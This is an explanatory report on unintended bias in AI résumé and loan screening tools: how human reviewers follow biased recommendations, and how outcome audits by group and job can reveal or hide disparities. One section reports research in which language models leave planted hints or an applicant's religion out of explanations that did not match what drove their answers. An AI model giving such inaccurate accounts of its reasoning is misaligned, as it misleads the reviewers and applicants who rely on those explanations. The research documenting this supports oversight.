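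Prototypes mainly affected how much evidence participants needed to flag a decision as discriminatory. They needed less when the decision matched the usual expectations about sex discrimination, and less when it denied someone a pay rise than when it granted one. Jakob and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found people were slower to see discrimination in undeserved favours than in undeserved harm. A shortlist contains only people the tool favoured, so a reviewer sees the favours, which people are less likely to question, and not the harms.

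None of these experiments tested a preference for a university. In one experiment by Hsee and Li, participants read about a political leader who chose half of the applicants for a committee. Rhode Islanders made up 36% of both the applicants and those chosen, but participants who saw only the chosen members thought the leader had favoured Rhode Island, presumably because they expected such a small state to have few members. A cluster of graduates from an obscure college might therefore raise suspicion even when the tool is neutral, while the same number from a large, famous university might seem normal.

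### Showing the reviewer which features mattered

An employer could try to solve the problem by showing the recruiter what drove each recommendation. Goyal and colleagues tested this in lending rather than hiring, with 350 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each participant judged 20 loan applicants, one at a time, after seeing a model's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time.

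The profiles came from real loans, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented sex and, in some conditions, an invented university. They arranged the data so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, and the model learned to rate women lower. The model used sex directly for some participants and university for the others, so that attending a women's college became a proxy for being a woman. All the colleges had similar rankings, so prestige was an unlikely reason to prefer one.

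In each set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. Its parity, the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, was 0.67. Goyal and colleagues then measured parity in the participants' own decisions.

Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. The chart came directly from the weights of a simple model, so it was accurate. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of the participants whose model used the university also saw which colleges were associated with women, while the others got a general warning about proxies. The effects were:

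| | Model used sex | Model used women's colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations: rating of the model's fairness | Lower | No significant change |
| Explanations: parity | Down 0.13 | Down 0.10 |
| Disclosure without explanations: parity | No significant change | No significant change |
| Disclosure with explanations: parity | No significant change | Up 0.10 (general warning) or 0.16 (links to colleges shown) |
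| Both, compared with neither: parity | No significant change | No significant change |

Explanations helped participants notice that a model was using sex, but not that it was using women's colleges as a proxy. Participants who could see that the model was unfair still moved their decisions towards its predictions. Approvals of women fell by 13 percentage points when the model used sex and by seven when it used women's colleges, while approvals of men hardly changed.

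Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people used their own opinions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some adopted the model's preference, writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college" or that one from a mixed college had "attended a good university". The chart was meant to help them question the model, but some treated it as information about the college.

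Telling participants about the bias and the link between college and sex made them more likely to call the model unfair, with or without explanations. It improved their decisions only when they also had explanations, probably because the chart showed them which predictions to correct. One participant who had received only the general warning wanted to act on it but wasn't sure whether Bryn Mawr was a women's college, though they thought it was.

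Participants given both explanations and disclosure made decisions no more equal than those of participants given neither. The disclosure mostly undid the harm that the explanations had caused.

It is unclear how far this applies to recruiters. The participants were not professional lenders, and they never saw the whole pool. The researchers had also designed the data so that women repaid late more often, which made the bias predictive. Explanations therefore made decisions slightly more accurate as well as less equal. A preference for University A in the running example has no such justification. On the other hand, a university seems more relevant to programming than to repaying a loan, so recruiters might accept it as a reason more readily than the participants did.

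If the software company's tool listed "university" among its reasons, the recruiter would learn something true about the model but could not tell whether the preference was justified. To judge that, she would need to know how A's share of the shortlist compares with its share of the applicants, and that far fewer of A's applicants are women. Most importantly, she would need evidence about whether A graduates do the job better. Without that evidence, she might see "university" listed and simply conclude that A is a good one.

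### Reasons that leave out the cause

The explanations in that experiment were at least accurate. A prompted language model normally generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation need not match the computation that produced the score.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with something like a memorised table. When they asked how it got the answer, its output gave the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A model that scores a résumé could likewise produce the reasons a recruiter would normally give, such as relevant experience, even if something else raised the score.

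Most of the evidence comes from tests that plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned it. Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but they still often leave out the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

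*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 70% of the time, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was broader, so these percentages depend heavily on the test. The models also acknowledged a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a Stanford professor's opinion only 54%.

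The gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more to a recruiter, because many products show only the answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the hint may be missing because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a recruiter who reads only the answer misses the hint.

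Unlike these tests, a résumé contains no explicit hint, so the model has to infer what a university or a name suggests. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, although they studied deference to a user's opinions rather than hiring. Fifteen models answered questions on which the user had a known leaning. Some prompts summarised that leaning, and others included raw material, such as emails, that revealed it. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the user's view when they had to infer that view.

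Asking the models to explain how each source shaped the answer didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read individual transcripts and score how far each answer catered to the user. Its scores would rank a response that catered to the user above one that didn't 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most two percentage points, so even a capable reader with the full text can't learn much from one case.

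Some researchers think that hint tests make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since it may describe the steps that led to an answer without listing every influence on them. This is a reasonable objection to calling the whole explanation false, but an explanation that is correct about an applicant's skills and omits the effect of the university still won't help a recruiter find the preference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unmentioned biases with ordinary questions that had no planted hints. Models trained to reason did better but still had these biases.

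Arcuschin and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem. It approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either explanation. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and someone reviewing a real application would see only one of them.

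## What reviewers do with a biased recommendation

A reviewer could correct a tool's preference without noticing it if she judged every application on its merits and ignored the tool's recommendations. The preference would then affect only which applicants reached her. In practice, people give recommendations some weight. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Experiments on hiring have found evidence of both.

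### Recommendations that favour one race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the United States through Prolific to screen résumés for 16 jobs. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth had experience in the wrong field. Each man's name and his memberships in student and heritage associations indicated his race. An earlier group of raters had judged the four qualified candidates' work histories to be of about equal quality.

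The researchers dropped trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate and some in which the recommendations contained an error. This left 1,526 trials. In each, the participant had chosen three men, one or two of whom were White.

Participants did the first trial without recommendations. In the other three, a simulated tool recommended some of the candidates. A neutral tool recommended one man from each group, and a severely biased one recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased tool favoured White men as often as three real embedding models had in a simulation, or favoured the other men equally often. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose mostly White men:

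| Tool's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for other men | 25% | 23% |
| Only White men | 90% | 85% |
| Only other men | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. For high-status jobs, the tool favoured White men about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants showed some resistance to severe bias, but their choices were only 9 to 15 percentage points less extreme than the recommendations.

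These figures overstate the gap in individual candidates' chances, because a mostly White selection still includes one of the two other men. When 90% of selections are mostly White, a White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and another candidate has a 55% chance, for an impact ratio of 0.58. Moderate bias produces a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios would fail the four-fifths rule, while participants' choices for the same jobs without a tool would pass easily.

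As in the earlier tests with near-identical résumés, matching the candidates makes the effect look larger than it would be among real applicants. Under the same normal model, if the differences reviewers saw between candidates were three times as large, a recommendation that produced a 90% preference would instead produce one of about 67%.

### Scepticism and bias training

Participants who had a low opinion of the advice still followed it. Among those who rated it as poor, the probability of a mostly White selection for high-status jobs was about 45 points lower when the tool recommended only non-White men than when there was no tool. People who said the recommendations weren't important to their decisions changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes about high- and low-status jobs, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes.

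Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to recognise, which helped sceptics resist it. If so, a preference for one university or a particular phrasing should be especially hard to resist, since it doesn't match any familiar stereotype. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after finishing. Some may have relied on it at the time and thought less of it afterwards.

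The experiment also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. For high-status jobs, participants who took it before screening were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. The University of Washington announced this as a 13% drop in bias.

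The evidence for such a drop is weak. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the tool's recommendations. Taking the test may have changed how participants saw the candidates without making them less likely to follow the tool.

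### Professionals who knew about the bias

Hiring and lending professionals followed a tool much less closely in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding sets of four numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

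About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used sex and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed participants how much weight the generic model gave to each feature and told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

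The warning had no detectable effect on how closely participants followed the model; they followed both models only slightly. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

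The generic model still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men and those with the fair model treated the sexes about equally. The fair model did not remove the preference for Germans.

Such weak compliance can have a visible effect because a tool pushes every reviewer in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences partly cancelled out, because 51% said they preferred male applicants and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. If a tool graded the man higher in every pair of a man and a woman, and reviewers followed its grades 55% of the time, they would select 45% of the women and 55% of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.82.

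Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another reason why knowing about a bias may not be enough. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Attention and the quality of the tool

A reviewer may look less carefully at applications when she believes the tool is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a model of this choice. In simplified form, suppose that a correct decision is worth 1, and that checking an application thoroughly always leads to the correct decision but costs $C$ in effort. If the tool is right with probability $a$, accepting its recommendation is worth $a$ and checking is worth $1-C$. The reviewer checks only if

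$$a<1-C$$

With $C=0.2$, the reviewer makes worse decisions with a more accurate tool. When the tool is right 75% of the time, she checks every recommendation and makes no mistakes. When it is right 85% of the time, she accepts every recommendation and makes mistakes in 15% of cases.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates met the standard. Recruiters worked either without a tool or with one that was right in about 75%, 85% or 100% of cases, and he told those with a tool how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards the results.

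Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time on each application than those with the 75% tool and followed its advice more often. They also scored significantly lower on a ten-point scale that combined whether a decision was correct with how confident the recruiter was in it. Accuracy alone differed little. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one.

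The paper's title is a little misleading, because a recruiter who had fallen asleep and accepted every recommendation from the better tool would have scored 85%. Recruiters looked less carefully with that tool but still overrode it, and they scored 74.4%. In every hundred applications, they must have overridden about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. It only just reached statistical significance, and the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentage. For example, one tool was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well". He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

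Those results are also the most relevant to unintended preferences, although the experiment didn't measure discrimination. The software company's recruiter would have good reason to relax, since 86% of her shortlist is qualified despite the tool's preference.

### Recruiters who made a tool's selections more equal

The main contrary evidence comes from recruiters doing their ordinary work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use this list and then search the database themselves, or only search. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

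The study compares selection rates for women and men, counting everyone with an available CV as an applicant. The average ratios were:

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the tool's list, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiter's own search, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiter's choices from the tool's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiter's own search after using the list | 0.876 |
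| All contacts when the recruiter used the list | 0.854 |

If the database contained equal numbers of men and women, a recruiter who contacted the top 23 people on the tool's list would contact about 9.5 women. Recruiters who used the list and then searched would contact about 10.6, or about one more woman per vacancy.

The ratio also rose as recruiters narrowed down the tool's list. It was 0.650 among the candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. The study interprets this as evidence that more deliberation leads to fairer results. But it inferred deliberation from the stage a candidate reached and didn't measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate.

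Recruiters may have corrected the tool without trying to. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex, which makes it difficult to choose more women deliberately. But if the tool underrated women, the women who still made its list would be better candidates, on average, than the men on it. A recruiter who chose the best people would then pick women at a higher rate than men. The study didn't test this explanation.

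Recruiters in the study decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may partly reflect differences between the jobs. The comparison within the vacancies where they used the list is more reliable. There, the top of the list had a ratio of 0.710, and the recruiters' choices from the list had a ratio of 0.791.

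None of these ratios accounts for qualifications. A shortage of female electricians, for example, would lower the ratio for an electrician's job even if the tool and the recruiter were fair. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired. One of the study's two authors works at Jobindex.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because a reviewer can improve on a tool's selections and still do worse than she would have done without the tool. When Jobindex recruiters chose from the tool's list, the ratio was between that of the tool alone and that of recruiters who skipped the list. Under severe bias, Wilson and colleagues found that participants' choices were less biased than the tool's but much more biased than choices made without it.

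The clearest difference between the Jobindex experiment and the others is that Jobindex recruiters could search beyond the tool's list, whereas participants in the other experiments had to judge the candidates they were given. The recruiters got their most equal results when they searched beyond the list, which is the only way to find good candidates whom the tool left out.

The time reviewers have probably matters, but the evidence is limited. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, while Jobindex recruiters saw about 106 candidates' summaries per vacancy and opened 24 of their CVs. The ratios at Jobindex varied from month to month, and the study suggests busy periods as a reason, when the company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy. The study doesn't compare busy and quiet periods directly.

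Expertise alone is an unlikely explanation. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't prevent discrimination, and hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the weaker tool but worse with the two more accurate ones. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to follow its recommendations when they were inconsistent.

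The evidence on visible bias is also mixed. According to Wilson and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed a bias for German or Turkish candidates. But when Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals about a bias, the professionals didn't rely on the model any less. Recruiters at Jobindex reduced a gap between men and women even though they couldn't see anyone's sex.

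Real differences between candidates might explain more than any of these factors. A recruiter can correct a tool's recommendation by choosing the better applicant only if one is noticeably better, and Wilson and colleagues deliberately removed such differences. To test this, researchers would have to give reviewers the same biased tool and vary how much the candidates differ.

### Oversight as a reason to trust a flawed tool

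Reviewers who correct only part of a tool's bias may make it easier for an employer to adopt the tool. Ben Green makes a version of this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people for oversight that people mostly can't provide. In his view, such policies give false reassurance about flawed algorithms and shift the blame for mistakes from the institutions that adopt the algorithms to the workers who operate them.

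The argument applies to hiring. Suppose the software company worries that a hiring tool is biased but buys it anyway because a recruiter will check the shortlist. If a rejected applicant complains, the company can say that a person made the final decision, even though that person never saw the application.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. On this view, a company that would have rejected the tool without the promise of human review should compare hiring with the tool and a reviewer to hiring without the tool, rather than only showing that the reviewer improves on the tool.

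Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that research on oversight has produced mixed results, including cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They propose four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risk.

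The recruiter with 15 shortlisted files can change the outcome for those 15 people, but she doesn't know enough to recognise the preference. She may not meet the last condition either if she puts her employer's interests before fairness, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews did. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

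This reply shows that human oversight can work, but accepting it also means accepting much of Green's point. An employer that accepts the four conditions has to show that its reviewers meet them, and it can't do that just by appointing a reviewer.

Collins instead concludes from Dell'Acqua's experiment that people should stay out of simple prediction tasks that an algorithm does better. That makes sense if overall accuracy is the only goal. But a tool that is right 85% of the time could make nearly all of its mistakes about one group of applicants, and removing the reviewer would not correct them.

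### Designing the review

Employers could ask reviewers to judge each application before seeing the tool's score. Reviewers would then have their own opinions to defend, and employers could count how often they change their minds after seeing the score, and which applicants benefit. This would take more work, because reviewers would have to assess every applicant without help.

None of these experiments had reviewers judge the same applicants before and after seeing a recommendation. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues completed one trial without recommendations and still followed the tool later, so practice at judging alone is probably not enough to prevent this. At Jobindex, recruiters got more equal results when they searched after seeing the tool's list than when they skipped it. But they chose when to use the list, so this is only weak evidence against always having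 people judge first.

Reading a random sample of rejected applications takes little time and can reveal that a tool is rejecting qualified people. The software company's tool rejects 790 applicants, of whom 320 are qualified, so a random sample of 20 would contain about eight qualified people. At the median of 31 seconds per résumé mentioned earlier, reading all 20 would take about ten minutes.

Such a sample wouldn't show why the tool rejected them. About 31% of the rejected University A graduates are qualified, compared with 42% of the other rejected applicants. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 270 applications from each group, but the tool rejected only 130 University A graduates.

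Group-level data solves this problem more easily. If the recruiter knew that the tool had shortlisted 35% of applicants from A and 17.5% of the others, she would see the disparity at once. With 1,000 applicants, it is far too large to be chance. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. They didn't test either measure, and in Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment, telling people about a model's bias made their decisions more equal only if they also saw explanations.

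Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend letting reviewers explain why they override a recommendation. This could reveal reviewers who override a fair tool to suit their own preferences, as some did in the experiment. But if only reviewers who disagree with the tool have to give reasons, agreeing becomes the easier choice. An employer could avoid this by asking for reasons for a random sample of all decisions.

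Another option is to change the list that reviewers see. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but not for those where people had strong preferences of their own.

Even a recruiter with perfect information can do little about a biased shortlist. To equalise the selection rates for University A and the others, she would have to remove 35 of the 70 A graduates, about 30 of whom are qualified. The qualified applicants from other universities would still be rejected. Correcting the bias requires someone who can change the model or the cutoff, or reopen the rejected applications.

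*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight of individual decisions from oversight of the system as a whole. In its proposed framework, the people responsible for the system monitor combined data over days or weeks, including how the system treats different groups, and can retrain or redesign it. Nobody has yet tested the framework in hiring, but it gives the job of finding unintended preferences to people who have the data to see them and the power to remove them.

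## Auditing outcomes: selection rates by group and by job

An outcome audit compares a screening tool's recommendations for different groups of applicants. It is the most common kind of audit because the auditor doesn't need to see the model, only a record of who applied, which group each person belonged to and what the tool recommended. It can find patterns that no reviewer could see in a shortlist, but the result depends heavily on a few choices the auditor makes before calculating anything.

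### Choosing the decision, the groups and the unit

The auditor first decides what counts as being selected. It could be a place on the shortlist, a score above some cutoff or an interview. With scores, the position of the cutoff can determine the result. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower:

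| Share of the higher group selected | Share of the lower group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.69 |

The same scores can pass the four-fifths rule with a lenient cutoff and fail it with a strict one. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual cutoff, or test several if a vendor's clients each choose their own.

Auditors next choose which groups to compare. US audits normally use sex and a few racial categories. Combining sex and race, for example to compare Black women with White men, can reveal a disparity that neither shows alone, but the groups are smaller, so their selection rates are less certain.

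The unit of analysis is the set of decisions over which the auditor calculates each rate, such as those for one job, one employer or everything a vendor screens. Bommasani and colleagues point out that US guidelines define adverse impact job by job.

The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio and tests whether the gap could easily be due to chance. If the two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants and selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, the two-proportion test is

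$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the selection rate of both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

### Passing by sex and failing by university

Suppose the software company audits the tool that shortlists 70 of the 200 applicants from University A and 140 of the 800 others. As before, 40 of the University A applicants and 400 of the others are women, and the tool treats men and women from the same university alike.

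| Groups compared | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 19.1% and 22.5% | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Other universities and University A | 17.5% and 35% | 0.50 | 5.4 |

The tool passes the audit by sex on both counts. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, *z* for women and men would rise to 4.2, so the gap would almost certainly be real, but the tool would still pass on the ratio, which would stay at 0.85. The tool fails badly when audited by university. An audit that covers only protected traits would approve it without finding that it selects graduates of university A at twice the rate of everyone else.

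The auditor could instead test every feature in the company's records. Chance would produce a gap as large as University A's less than once in ten million times, so that gap would stand out even among ten thousand features. But many other features would too, and most of them should. For example, a good tool selects people who can program far more often than people who can't.

To separate the two, the auditor has to compare applicants who are equally qualified. In this example, the tool shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants from A and 30% of those from elsewhere, so the ratio is still 0.50 and qualifications can't explain the gap. But this comparison requires a reliable measure of qualification that also covers rejected applicants, which few employers have.

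### How pooling hides a disparity

A vendor that screens for many jobs can pass an audit by combining them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates this with warehouse and finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67, against White applicants |
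| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The gap is highly significant in each job, with a *z* of 6.3. The combined data show no gap, which hides the disadvantage to Black applicants for finance jobs.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity even when it runs in the same direction in every job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective job. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 in both. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the tool recommends 54% of all Black applicants and 48% of all White applicants, even though Black applicants have the lower rate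 in both jobs. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also make a tool that treats everyone alike within each job look biased overall.

A vendor's average impact ratio can be good even when many of its jobs have bad ratios, because the ratios vary from job to job. If they average 0.93 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, about one job in ten has a ratio below 0.8.

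### Testing hundreds of jobs

If an auditor tests each job separately, some jobs will fail by chance. At the 5% level, about 39 of 772 jobs will show a significant gap even if the tool treats the groups alike in all of them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this. For each job, the auditor calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and sorts the *m* values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ for which

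$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and treats the first $k$ jobs as significant. Suppose five jobs have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three jobs count and the fourth, which would be significant by itself, doesn't. On average, at most 5% of the jobs this method picks out are false alarms.

Someone studying a whole vendor needs to correct for multiple testing, but a regulator investigating one employer about one job is running only one test. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

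Jobs with few applicants have the opposite problem. If 30 Black and 300 White applicants apply for a job and the tool recommends 58% of the White ones, it would have to recommend fewer than about 39% of the Black ones for the gap to be significant. That is a ratio of 0.68, so a job with a ratio of 0.75 would pass the significance test because so few Black people applied. Stratified tests such as the Mantel–Haenszel test compare the groups within each job and then add up the differences, so they can detect a small disadvantage repeated across many jobs without mixing the applicants together. They don't help when the disparities favor different groups in different jobs.

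### Applicants who don't report their race

Many applicants don't answer questions about race or sex, and some employers don't ask. An auditor can reasonably leave these people out if those who answer have about the same selection rate as others in their group. If applicants answer before they know the result, as pymetrics' applicants do after playing its games, a rejection can't affect who responds.

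The alternative is to guess each person's group from information such as a name or address. Wrong guesses tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 42% of another group of the same size, a ratio of 0.70. If the auditor puts 20% of each group in the other group, the rates appear to be 56.4% and 45.6%. The ratio is then 0.81, which is above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

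### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues were the first to study a vendor's real screening decisions across many employers. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The models scored applicants only on how they played pymetrics' games, not on their names, résumés, race or sex.

The researchers excluded applicants who hadn't reported their race, then dropped positions that had fewer than 30 applicants left. They tested the other positions for adverse impact and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

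| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled share relative to White applicants | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

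When the data are pooled across positions, no group comes close to failing the test for adverse impact. When the positions are tested separately, more than a tenth show adverse impact on Black applicants after correction for multiple tests, and 17.6% do without the correction. These positions drew more than their share of applications, so they account for about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

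If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Disparities by sex were much rarer, with 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men.

The rate also varied between occupations. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of the tested positions in computing and mathematics, 13.9% in business and finance, and 3.1% in sales. Pooling positions by occupation hid adverse impact in every occupation except architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but there were no more than ten tested positions for either group.

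Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on their group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to such a position. Summaries from Stanford HAI and in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* are slightly wrong because they give 26% as the share of applicants.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that they found roughly the pattern of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The pooled figures probably looked acceptable mainly because a minority of positions with large gaps were pooled with many that had small ones. Opposite disparities probably contributed less, since the published counts show adverse impact on White applicants in only four positions.

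### What might have caused the disparities

Nobody knows why these models disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and she relays a friend's point that risk aversion looks very different for someone living at the poverty line. She also suspects that the employees whose gameplay served as the benchmark were not very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence.

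The study also has no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Some of the traits the games measure might matter for some positions, which could justify part of a disparity. Or the games might predict nothing useful.

The pymetrics data can't show that these tools increase racial bias, as Stanford HAI's article claims, because they don't record whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The nearest comparison is an experiment with fictitious applications, in which Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The comparison is weak because the experiment measured callbacks for equally qualified applicants, while the pymetrics figures compare real applicants whose qualifications may differ.

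About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they couldn't count affected people who hadn't reported their race or test positions with too few reports. They are right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the untested positions differ from the tested ones. Many applicants were also outside the United States. London was the most common city in the data, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force there.

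The data end in 2022 and come from a single vendor with an unusual product, so they provide little evidence of how often résumé screeners or language models have the same problem.

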